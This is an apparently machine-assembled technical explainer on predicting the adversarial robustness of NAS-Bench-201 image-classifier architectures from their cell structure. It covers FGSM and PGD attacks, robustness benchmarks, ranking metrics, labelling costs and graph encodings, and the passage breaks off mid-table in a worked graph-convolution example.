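# Predicting the adversarial accuracy of neural architectures from their structure

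## What the predictor reads and what it predicts

A structure-only predictor of adversarial accuracy is a statistical model that estimates how well a neural network will withstand deliberate attacks on its inputs, given only a description of the network's architecture. The networks are nearly always small image classifiers. An attacker changes an image's pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Resistance to such attacks varies between architectures, and measuring it requires training and attacking each network. Researchers build predictors to avoid most of that work when comparing thousands of designs.

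Adversarial accuracy varies widely between architectures. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) selected 408 networks that had been trained the same way and contain the same convolutions, and so have the same number of trainable weights, but arrange them differently. Their accuracy, averaged over several attacks, ranged from about 20% to about 40%. Differences remain even when networks are trained specifically to resist attacks. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of architectures this way and found accuracies between roughly 40% and 70% under a simple one-step attack.

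### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two standard attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named perturbation budget. The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel, as a fraction of 255 because image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. At ε = 8/255 a pixel with value 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. For a network $f$ with trained weights $\theta$, and $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$,

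$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attack finds for image $i$, with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. The bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. The network with the best average robustness in Wu and colleagues' collection correctly classifies 79.4% of clean test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Under the one-step attack, its accuracy is 69.8% at a budget of ε = 3/255 and 53.7% at 8/255. A twenty-step attack at 8/255 lowers this to 48.2%.

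The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced. It uses the gradient of the network's loss $L$ (the error measure that training tries to reduce) with respect to the pixels:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attack changes each pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible attack within the budget, because every pixel would contribute as much as it could. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so many tiny contributions add up to a large change in the output. Real networks are only approximately linear, so a single step can miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

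Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is that longer search. It takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result back into the permitted range around the original image:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the clipping. Wu and colleagues' test uses twenty steps of 1/255 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, so a pixel can reach the edge of its range in eight steps, leaving twelve to adjust the other pixels.

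In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in distinct places but at very similar loss values. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. These results suggest, but do not prove, that PGD comes close to the worst case. Measured robust accuracy is therefore strictly an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbation within the budget, since an attack can fail where a successful perturbation exists.

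The same paper casts adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them, as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part of adversarial training searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *HERCULES*, a survey of automated network design (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), still calls adversarial training the most effective defence.

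Measuring adversarial accuracy also takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues used seven PGD steps during training, so each pass over an image takes about eight gradient computations, where ordinary training takes one. Testing adds twenty gradient computations per image for each budget, or 200,000 for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Covering all their architectures once on one dataset took 350 graphics processors (GPUs) about 34 hours, or 1.8 GPU hours per network. Although the networks are tiny, the full collection, with three datasets and three repetitions, took about 107,000 GPU hours.

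### The set of architectures under comparison

Researchers need so many measurements for neural architecture search, the automated design of networks. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides it into a search space (the set of candidate architectures), a strategy for choosing which candidates to try, and a way of evaluating them. Evaluation takes most of the computation. One early search that the paper cites used 800 GPUs for 28 days on CIFAR-10 and optimized only clean accuracy.

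Most work on predicting robust accuracy uses NAS-Bench-201 (Dong and Yang, 2020), a search space built so that researchers could look up results instead of training networks themselves. Every network in it has an initial convolution, then three stages that each contain five copies of a small graph called a cell, and finally a layer that outputs the class. Fixed blocks between the stages halve the image resolution and double the number of channels, from 16 to 32 to 64. Networks differ only in their cell, which is the same in all three stages.

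The cell has 4 nodes, which we can number 0 to 3. Node 0 is the input and node 3 the output. An edge runs from every node to every later one, which makes 6 edges, and each edge carries one of 5 operations:

- a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged
- "zeroize", which deletes the edge

A node adds up whatever arrives on its incoming edges. Six independent choices among five operations give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells.

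Many of these are duplicates. For example, if the edge from node 0 to node 1 is a skip connection, both nodes hold the same values. Swapping the operations on the edges from node 0 to node 2 and from node 1 to node 2 then doesn't change what the cell computes. Skip connections and deleted edges create so many duplicates that Jung and colleagues count only 6,466 distinct architectures.

For NAS-Bench-201, a structure-only predictor takes a four-node graph with six labelled edges as input and outputs one number, such as accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. The input does not include the dataset, the training method, the attack or its budget. The predictor's training measurements fix all four, and changing any of them changes the quantity it predicts. The evidence is also narrow in scale, because the benchmark covers only three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has images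 of the same size in 100 classes, and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 16×16 pixels.

### Four ways to estimate robust accuracy

The direct way to measure robust accuracy is to train each architecture fully and attack it. Weight-sharing evaluation trains one large network, the supernet, which contains every candidate, and attacks each candidate using the supernet's weights. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) examined 1,000 sampled architectures this way. A zero-cost proxy is a score computed from an untrained network, usually with a single batch of images, and intended to correlate with performance after training. A structure-only predictor fits a regression from architecture graphs to measured robust accuracies and applies it to new graphs.

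| Method | What must run once, in advance | What must run for each new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Train and attack | Nothing | Full training, then an attack on every test image |
| Weight-sharing evaluation | Training of the supernet | An attack, with weights taken from the supernet |
| Zero-cost proxy | Nothing | Usually one forward and one backward pass on one batch |
| Structure-only predictor | Training and attacking a sample of architectures, then fitting the predictor | The predictor itself, on the graph |

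A structure-only predictor uses little compute during the search, but building it can take much more. Song and colleagues criticise an earlier classification of these methods for counting only search time and leaving out the time spent building the evaluation method. The predictor spares researchers from attacking new designs, but it learns from measured robust accuracies, and someone has to train and attack networks to obtain them. With Wu and colleagues' procedure, which takes about 1.8 GPU hours per network, labelling 500 NAS-Bench-201 networks would take about 920 GPU hours, against 11,900 for all 6,466. The predictor therefore saves compute for anyone who wants to compare the whole space, but anyone with only fifty candidates would use less by training and attacking them directly.

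The labels also limit what a predictor can reveal. If they come from FGSM, a one-step attack, the predictor predicts accuracy under FGSM, which can overstate a network's robustness.

The methods overlap. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, fed fifteen proxy scores into a regression model and trained it on the measured accuracies of 80% of the NAS-Bench-201 architectures, so the model still needed thousands of labels despite its zero-cost inputs. Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, replaced the proxies with properties of the graph, such as operation counts and path lengths, which can be computed without running the network.

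The original papers use the word "surrogate" for more than one of these things. Lukasik and colleagues use it for a trained model that predicts performance, as does *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (2022). Elsewhere it means a network that stands in for another network. *NSGANetV2* (Lu, Deb and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in both senses, for a model that predicts accuracy from a coded architecture and for a supernet. In research on attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines a surrogate as the accessible network on which an attacker prepares adversarial examples meant to fool an inaccessible one. Calling the regression model a "predictor" and the network with shared weights a "supernet" avoids the confusion.

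### Scoring a predicted ranking

An architecture search needs a predictor that ranks architectures correctly, so whether its errors are small enough depends on how far apart the architectures are in accuracy. *ProARD* (2025) trains a small neural network to predict both clean and robust accuracy, and reports a typical error of 0.72 percentage points for robust accuracy on 300 test architectures. That error is negligible when two networks are ten points apart, but it can easily reverse the order of two that differ by half a point.

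Kendall's tau measures agreement between two orderings. Take every pair of networks and check whether the predictor puts the two in the same order as the measurements do. With $n$ networks there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. Suppose four networks have these accuracies under PGD:

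| Network | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 44% |
| B | 45% | 47% |
| C | 41% | 40% |
| D | 36% | 39% |

The predictor orders five of the six pairs correctly and wrongly places B above A, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Because τ depends only on the order of the predictions, subtracting ten points from every prediction would make them poor estimates of accuracy without changing τ.

Tau converts directly into a share of correct pairs. Let $p$ be the fraction in the right order. Without ties the fraction in the wrong order is $1-p$, so $\tau = p-(1-p) = 2p-1$, and therefore

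$$p = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

For the four networks this gives (1 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.83, which is five out of six. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. The 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 architectures form about 20.9 million pairs, so about 2.1 million would be in the wrong order. Tied networks add nothing to the numerator in this version of the formula, so the conversion is inaccurate when an attack is strong enough to push many networks to the same accuracy.

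Tau also penalises swapping two poor networks as much as swapping the two best, although someone searching for a robust design cares only about the top of the ranking. Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, therefore also report precision among the top K, which is the fraction of the predictor's top K networks that are truly in the top K. They set K as a proportion of the search space, but it can also be a number of networks. In the example above, precision is 0 for K = 1, because the predictor ranks B first and the best network is A. For K = 2 it is 1, because A and B fill the first two places in both rankings. Random ordering would score K divided by the number of networks on average, so a precision of 30% among the top 5% is six times the level expected by chance.

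The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same ranking. Ning and colleagues ranked architectures in one large search space by their loss with supernet weights, and compared this with the ranking by clean accuracy. Tau was 0.512, meaning about three quarters of the pairs were in the right order, but precision among the top 5% was only 31%.

A search can still succeed with low precision if the researcher plans to train and attack every network on the shortlist, because only one of them needs to be excellent. *Architecture Augmentation for Performance Predictor Based on Graph Isomorphism* (2022) reports a measure that suits this case, the best true rank among the predictor's top K networks. For the four networks, it is 2 when K = 1 and 1 when K = 2, so the researcher would have found A by attacking the top two networks instead of only the first.

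## Choosing the attack, the training method and the labelled networks

A label is the measured robust accuracy of one trained network, and it holds only for one combination of image dataset, training method, attack and perturbation budget. Two published collections of labels cover NAS-Bench-201, one for networks trained normally and one for networks trained adversarially.

### Labels from ordinary training

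Dong and Yang had already trained every network in NAS-Bench-201 for 200 epochs (passes over the training images) and released the weights, so Jung and colleagues did not have to train any networks. Dong and Yang varied the training images only by random flips and crops, so the networks were not trained on attacked images. Jung and colleagues loaded one set of weights for each of the 6,466 distinct architectures on each of the three image datasets, 19,398 networks in all, and ran four attacks on them.

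| Attack | How it searches | Length | Budgets, in 255ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step | 1 step | 0.1, 0.5, every whole number from 1 to 8, and 255 |
| PGD | Many small gradient steps | 40 steps | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| APGD | PGD with steps that shrink over time | 100 steps | Same as PGD |
| Square | Random search without gradients | 5,000 tries | Same as PGD |

Square is a useful check on the other three attacks. Sometimes a network resists gradient-based attacks only because its gradients point the wrong way, even though adversarial examples exist close by. Square needs only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

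The collection therefore holds 32 robust accuracies per network and dataset, and the choice among them matters a great deal. Jung and colleagues ran several search methods on CIFAR-10, first for high clean accuracy and then for high FGSM accuracy at 1/255. The best method was local search, which repeatedly moves from a network to a slightly different one that performs better. The table gives local search's average results over 100 runs, in per cent, with every attack at 1/255. The top row gives the best value in the whole space for each column, so its values may come from different networks.

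| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the space | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Search on clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Search on FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |

Searching on FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy raises PGD accuracy by 7 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 point. The search comes within 0.2 points of the best possible FGSM accuracy, but it falls about 11 points short of the best PGD accuracy and 31 points short of the best APGD accuracy. Since it is already so close to the best FGSM accuracy, even a perfect predictor of FGSM accuracy would leave those gaps.

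Among the 408 equal-sized networks with mean robust accuracies of 20% to 41%, the 20 most robust tend to place their only two convolutions, both 3×3, one after the other. Almost none of them has a convolution on an edge directly from the cell's input to node 2 or to the output. However, one attack at one budget makes a clearer training label than a mean over all attacks and budgets, which is hard to interpret because it hides the differences between attacks. If all 32 entries in the mean count equally, FGSM gets 11/32 of the weight, and some of the rest goes to budgets at which nearly every network fails.

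The image dataset matters too. In this collection, architectures rank somewhat similarly on the three datasets under FGSM, but under the other attacks the correlation between datasets is close to zero or negative. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 labels under PGD therefore can't replace one trained on CIFAR-100 labels, at least when the networks have had only ordinary training.

### Labels from adversarial training

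Wu and colleagues trained the same 6,466 architectures from scratch to create NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each network adversarially for 50 epochs, altering the training images with a seven-step PGD attack that had a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They used three random seeds on each of the three datasets, so the work involved 58,194 training runs and took 107,000 GPU hours.

The tests are FGSM and twenty-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard test that combines two kinds of APGD, Square, and an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This collection covers far fewer perturbation budgets than the other one, but AutoAttack is a stricter test than any single attack.

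The team also checked for misleading gradients. They grouped the architectures by the number of deleted edges, took the most robust network from each of five groups and attacked it with both PGD and Square at 3/255. PGD reduced accuracy at least as much as Square in four of the five networks. The other network, with four of its six edges deleted, kept 45.3% accuracy under PGD and 44.3% under Square. PGD labels may therefore overstate the robust accuracy of very sparse cells by about one percentage point.

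To compare the two collections, Wu and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the networks' positions in two rankings. Like Kendall's tau it runs from −1 to 1, but it usually gives a higher number for the same data. These are the coefficients on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255:

| Rankings compared | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
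| Clean and FGSM accuracy | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Clean and PGD accuracy | 0.985 | 0.322 |
| FGSM and PGD accuracy | 0.998 | 0.487 |

After adversarial training, the clean, FGSM and PGD labels rank the architectures in almost the same order, so a high score on the PGD labels may only show that a predictor ranks clean accuracy well. If clean and PGD accuracy followed a joint normal distribution, a Spearman coefficient of 0.985 between them would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.89. A predictor that ranked the networks perfectly by clean accuracy, using no information about attacks, would then score about 0.89 on the PGD labels. Anyone who fits a predictor to these labels should report that baseline beside the predictor's score.

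The agreement is weaker among the best networks, which are the ones a search aims to find, but the practical difference is small. Local search on clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Local search on PGD accuracy reached 48.1%, and the network with the best average robustness has 48.2%. Using robust labels instead of clean ones therefore gained 0.3 points, compared with 7 points for FGSM labels in the collection with ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks also rank similarly across the three datasets, so a CIFAR-10 label predicts a network's rank on CIFAR-100 better than it does after ordinary training.

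### Which collection suits which question

Jung and colleagues' labels suit the question of how a network's design affects its robustness without adversarial training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, argue that this is the right setting for studying architecture. They evolve convolutional networks for robustness and leave adversarial training out of the search because it would hide what the architecture contributes.

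That reasoning is sound for research into architecture, but someone who wants a robust classifier will almost certainly train it adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the best architecture after ordinary training averages about 30% accuracy over FGSM and PGD attacks at 3/255 and 8/255, compared with about 60% for the best architecture after adversarial training. The labels of Wu and colleagues are therefore the relevant ones for choosing a network to train adversarially.

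The two sets of labels are not interchangeable. PGD accuracy at 8/255 after ordinary training has a Spearman correlation of only 0.382 with the same measurement after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues conclude that an architecture chosen from the older collection may not be robust after adversarial training. Their table suggests a narrower conclusion, because PGD accuracy after adversarial training correlates at 0.970 with clean accuracy after ordinary training and at 0.937 with FGSM accuracy after ordinary training. The older collection therefore contains most of the information needed to rank the adversarially trained networks. Its PGD accuracy at 8/255 is a poor guide to that ranking because networks with ordinary training get almost nothing right at that budget.

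Adversarial accuracy after ordinary training also depends on how long the network trains. The best network that Valentim and colleagues evolved had 33% accuracy against FGSM after the short training that was feasible during the search. Longer training, still without adversarial images, raised this to 47%. Labels from a shortened schedule can therefore differ greatly from those of fully trained networks, and the ranking may also change if some architectures gain more than others.

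### How the budget changes what a label means

The table below shows how the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks declines as the PGD budget grows. The first, architecture number 0 in the older collection, had ordinary training. The second is the most robust of the adversarially trained networks with no deleted edges. Because the architectures differ, only the way their accuracy declines can be compared.

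| Budget, in 255ths | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 81.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 58.2% | – |
| 1 | 29.5% | – |
| 2 | 3.4% | – |
| 3 | 0.2% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.0% | – |
| 8 | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| 16 | – | 17.7% |
| 32 | – | 0.8% |
| 64 | – | 0.0% |

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus whatever the attack takes away:

$$r_\varepsilon(a) = c(a) - d_\varepsilon(a),$$

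where $c(a)$ is the clean accuracy of architecture $a$ and $d_\varepsilon(a)$ is the loss under attack. At a very small budget, $d_\varepsilon$ is a few points for every network, while clean accuracy varies by tens of points across the search space. One NAS-Bench-201 network, whose cell contains only skip connections, has a clean accuracy of 54.3%, against about 94% for the best. The ranking by $r_\varepsilon$ then hardly differs from the ranking by $c$, and the label is almost a copy of clean accuracy.

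At a large budget the attack removes nearly all of a network's accuracy, so $d_\varepsilon$ is close to $c$ and every label is close to zero. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 0.2% is 20 correct answers and 0.1% is 10. That difference could easily come from the random initialisation, so a predictor fitted to such labels learns mostly noise. Networks with exactly 0% are tied, so the labels cannot rank them.

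The close link between robust and clean accuracy comes from the size of the attack budget. Kadlecová and colleagues attribute it to the fact that robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but that limit also holds at 8/255, where the correlation after ordinary training is only 0.322. Their experiments use FGSM and PGD at 0.1/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 on networks with ordinary training. Judging by architecture 0, the labels at 0.1/255 mainly test whether a predictor can estimate clean accuracy, and those at 1/255 are the most informative about robustness.

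Adversarial training raises the useful range of perturbation sizes but doesn't remove the problem. Among the five networks in the check for misleading gradients, the one with four deleted edges is the weakest at 8/255, with 31.9% accuracy under PGD against 48.3% for the network in the table. At 32/255 the order reverses, and the sparse network has 1.9% against 0.8%. This doesn't make the sparse network the more robust design, but a predictor trained on labels collected at 32/255 would learn to rank it higher.

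In their evolutionary search, Valentim and colleagues also expected stronger attacks to push the whole population's accuracy to nearly zero. The search would then be unable to tell better candidates from worse ones, so they used FGSM and accepted that it overstates the networks' robustness. A smaller perturbation budget solves the problem without requiring a weaker attack method. Under PGD at 1/255, accuracy still varies widely among networks with ordinary training. The best reaches 58.9%, while those that local search finds by clean accuracy average 41.2%.

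A small pilot can settle the choice of attack budget for a new search space. It is enough to train a few dozen random architectures, attack them at several budgets, and check how widely the robust accuracies spread and how closely they follow clean accuracy. A good budget gives a wide spread and a ranking that differs noticeably from the ranking by clean accuracy.

The label also depends on which images are counted in the denominator. Valentim and colleagues divide by the number of images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Some of their evolved networks scored very well on this measure by giving the same answer for nearly every image. Such a network classifies only about a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly, but an attack rarely changes those correct answers. The team had to add a rule that penalises these networks. Dividing by all test images, as in the definition of robust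 accuracy above, avoids the problem because such a network can't score more than about 10%.

### How many networks to label, and which

The number of labelled networks used for training varies widely between studies. Kadlecová and colleagues train their predictors on 32, 128 or 1,024 networks, while Lukasik and colleagues, with their 80% share, used more than 5,000. Results from small samples depend heavily on which networks are drawn, since a sample of 32 may include very few robust ones. A result from a single draw of 32 is therefore not very reliable, which is why Kadlecová and colleagues repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

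The simplest way to choose which networks to label is to sample them at random, so that each kind of architecture appears about as often as it does in the space. The alternative is to choose them as the search proceeds. *BANANAS* (2019) is a well-known example of this approach, called Bayesian optimization. It fits a predictor to the networks labelled so far, uses it to pick promising candidates, measures those, and fits again. This concentrates the labels near the top of the ranking, where a search needs them, but leaves few for poor architectures. A score computed on networks chosen this way doesn't describe the predictor's accuracy over the whole space. With either method, the test networks should be a separate random sample.

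The population from which the networks are sampled also matters. Kadlecová and colleagues reasonably exclude NAS-Bench-201 networks in which deleted edges leave a branch unreachable, since that branch does nothing. However, their scores then describe a different population from scores on the full set of 6,466 architectures.

Training the same architecture twice gives two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Suppose that two architectures truly differ by Δ points and that each training run adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ points. If we average $k$ runs of each, the measured order is right with probability

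$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ and σ both at 0.3 points, one run of each gives the right order 76% of the time and three runs 89%. Noisy test labels therefore limit the score of any predictor, however good, and the limit is tightest among the best networks, which differ least.

Three training runs per network are common. NAS-Bench-101, an older benchmark, has three runs for each of its 423,624 networks, and *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) uses their mean test accuracy as the true value. Wu and colleagues also have three runs, while the robustness labels for ordinary training come from one set of weights per architecture and dataset. With fixed compute, it usually makes sense to repeat runs for the test networks but train more architectures once each for the training set, because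 a regression averages out some of the errors across similar architectures.

The choice of test images also adds noise. On the small ImageNet dataset, *BANANAS* reports that the network with the lowest validation error has a test error of 53.9%, and that 23 networks with a higher validation error have a lower test error, the lowest being 53.2%. The benchmark's test set for this dataset has only 3,000 images, so an accuracy near 46% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.46\times0.54/3000}$, or about 0.9 points, which is larger than the 0.7-point gap between the two networks. These are clean accuracies, but robust accuracies measured on the same images are also subject to this sampling noise.

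### Merging duplicate cells before the split

Many ways of filling the NAS-Bench-201 cell are equivalent, so each distinct cell has 2.4 encodings on average. If the encodings are split at random, many test cells will have an equivalent encoding in the training set. The predictor can then score well by memorizing that encoding's label, which doesn't test how it would handle a new design.

*Dynamic Ensemble of Low-fidelity Experts* (2023), a study that predicts ordinary accuracy, splits the benchmark this way, with 7,813 encodings for training and 7,812 for validation. A short calculation shows how much such a split leaks. Take a test encoding whose cell has $m$ encodings in all. Each of its $m-1$ twins lands in the training half with a probability of about one half, so the chance that at least one does is

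$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{m-1} \;\ge\; \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

Summing the right-hand side over the $m$ encodings of one cell gives $m-1$, and summing that over all cells gives 15,625 − 6,466 = 9,159. Dividing by 15,625 gives the average share of test encodings for which the training set contains another encoding of the same cell, which is at least 58.6%.

This inflates the score more when the encoder maps twins to the same vector, because the predictor can then look up the answer, and less when it gives them quite different vectors. Twins have nearly or exactly equal labels. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 encodings, so twins' clean accuracies were measured separately and differ only by noise. In the robustness collection for ordinarily trained networks, twins share one measurement. Its metadata file lists, for every encoding, the number of the equivalent network that the team attacked. For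 encoding 1832, for example, that is network 309.

That file makes it easy to group the encodings by the network they represent and keep one from each group before splitting the data. Merging also corrects the sampling, because a random draw from the 15,625 encodings is ten times as likely to pick a cell with ten encodings as a cell with one. Wu and colleagues label only the 6,466 distinct architectures, so their table can safely be split without this step.

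### What the labels cost

Each run in NAS-RobBench-201 took about 1.84 GPU hours, including both the adversarial training and the tests. At that rate, the sample sizes of Kadlecová and colleagues would cost the following number of GPU hours with adversarially trained networks:

| Architectures | One run each | Three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 59 | 177 |
| 128 | 236 | 707 |
| 1,024 | 1,885 | 5,654 |
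| 6,466 (all) | 11,900 | 35,700 |

A realistic project also needs test labels. Suppose it trains the predictor on 1,024 architectures with one run each and tests it on 300 others with three runs each. That makes 1,924 runs and about 3,540 GPU hours, or 18 days on eight GPUs. The test set takes nearly half of the GPU time, although it has fewer than a quarter of the architectures. These hours are for the NVIDIA T4, a modest, rather old card, so newer hardware would take fewer. Larger networks or images would take many more. Labels from a supernet avoid the separate training runs, but they measure each architecture using weights it shares with other architectures.

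Training takes nearly all of the computation. On CIFAR-10, 50 epochs over 50,000 images with eight gradient computations per image require 20 million gradient computations per network. A forty-step PGD attack on the 10,000 test images requires 400,000, or 2% of that. Someone who has the trained weights can therefore relabel 1,000 networks for another perturbation budget in roughly 37 GPU hours, whereas retraining them would take 1,840.

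With short attacks, correcting a wrong choice of attack or budget takes little compute if the weights were saved, but changing the training method means retraining every network and computing every label again. Only very long attacks take a lot of compute to rerun. Square, with 5,000 tries at each of seven budgets, could run a network up to 350 million times on the CIFAR-10 test set, although it can stop on each image as soon as it finds a wrong answer.

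## Encoding an architecture as a vector

A structure-only predictor consists of an encoder, which turns an architecture into a fixed-length vector called the embedding, and a regression head, which turns the embedding into a predicted accuracy. The head can predict different accuracies for two architectures only if their embeddings differ, so the choice of encoder limits how accurate the predictor can become, however much it is trained.

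We can follow one NAS-Bench-201 cell through the main encoders. Its six edges carry these operations:

| Edge | Operation |
|---|---|
| 0→1 | 3×3 convolution |
| 0→2 | zeroize |
| 1→2 | 3×3 convolution |
| 0→3 | skip connection |
| 1→3 | 1×1 convolution |
| 2→3 | skip connection |

If the input is $x$, node 1 holds $y = C_3(x)$ and the output is $x + C_3'(y) + C_1(y)$, where each $C$ is a convolution with its own weights. A 3×3 convolution feeds two parallel convolutions, and a shortcut adds the original input to their sum.

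### One-hot encoding

The simplest encoding gives each edge five positions, one per operation, and puts a 1 in the position of the operation that the edge carries. With the operations in the order 3×3 convolution, 1×1 convolution, pooling, skip connection, zeroize, and the edges in the order of the table, the example cell becomes 30 numbers:

10000 00001 10000 00010 01000 00010

This vector describes the cell completely, but it doesn't encode how the edges connect. It doesn't indicate that the first and third groups belong to consecutive edges, or that a 1 at the start of either group means the same operation. The regression has to learn both facts from the labels.

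One-hot encoding also gives different vectors to cells that do the same computation. Swapping the operations on edges 1→2 and 1→3 leaves the example cell's output unchanged, because both convolutions still read $y$ and their results end up in the same sum. In total, six fillings compute this function. *A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) therefore defines an encoding as a "multi-function", which may assign several vectors to one architecture.

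The swap changes 4 of the 30 numbers, even though the resulting network is identical to the original. Swapping the operations on 0→1 and 1→3 instead also changes 4 numbers, but produces a different network, with the 1×1 convolution first and two 3×3 convolutions after it. The one-hot distance from the original is therefore the same for both networks.

### From a cell to a matrix

A graph encoder takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix records which nodes connect, and the feature matrix has one row per node describing its operation. In NAS-Bench-101, the nodes represent operations, so both matrices follow directly from the cell. In NAS-Bench-201, the edges represent operations, so the graph must be converted first.

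The usual conversion of a NAS-Bench-201 cell turns each of its six edges into a node, adds an input node and an output node, and connects two operations when one starts where the other ends. Every converted cell has the same adjacency matrix, since the cells differ only in their operations. Ning, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic Graph-based Neural Architecture Encoding Scheme for Predictor-based NAS*, suspect that this is why graph convolutions did poorly on the converted cells.

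Dudziak, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *BRP-NAS*, avoid the problem by simplifying the graph. They detach the nodes for zeroize and skip connections, which do no computation, and then remove any operation that no longer lies on a path from input to output. If we let a direct connection take the place of each skip, the example cell shrinks to five nodes:

- "in", the input, which feeds a and out
- a, the first 3×3 convolution, which feeds b and c
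- b, the second 3×3 convolution, which feeds out
- c, the 1×1 convolution, which feeds out
- "out", the output

All six equivalent fillings shrink to this same graph, so a graph encoder gives them the same embedding. But the simplification also erases the difference between a cell that adds its input to the output once and a cell that adds it twice, over two separate routes of skip connections, because both get the same matrix of zeros and ones.

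### One graph convolution by hand

A graph convolution updates every node's features using those of its neighbours. Dudziak and colleagues use the rule

$$H^{l+1} = \sigma\big(A\,H^{l}\,W^{l}\big),$$

where $H^l$ holds the node features at layer $l$, $W^l$ is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, row $i$ of $A$ has a 1 for each node that feeds node $i$, and a 1 for node $i$ itself so that it keeps its own information.

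Real encoders start from one-hot node features, but two numbers per node are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first number be 2 for a 3×3 convolution, 1 for a 1×1 convolution and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 for the input node and 0 for the rest. With the nodes in the order in, a, b, c, out,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&1&0&1&0\\1&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^0=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\\2&0\\1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^0=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

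Training would normally set $W^0$, and the values here are only for illustration. The layer first adds up the features of each node and the nodes that feed it, then multiplies by $W^0$, and finally applies ReLU:

| Node | Start | Sum ($AH^0$) | Times $W^0$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| a | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| b | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −4) | (4, 0) |
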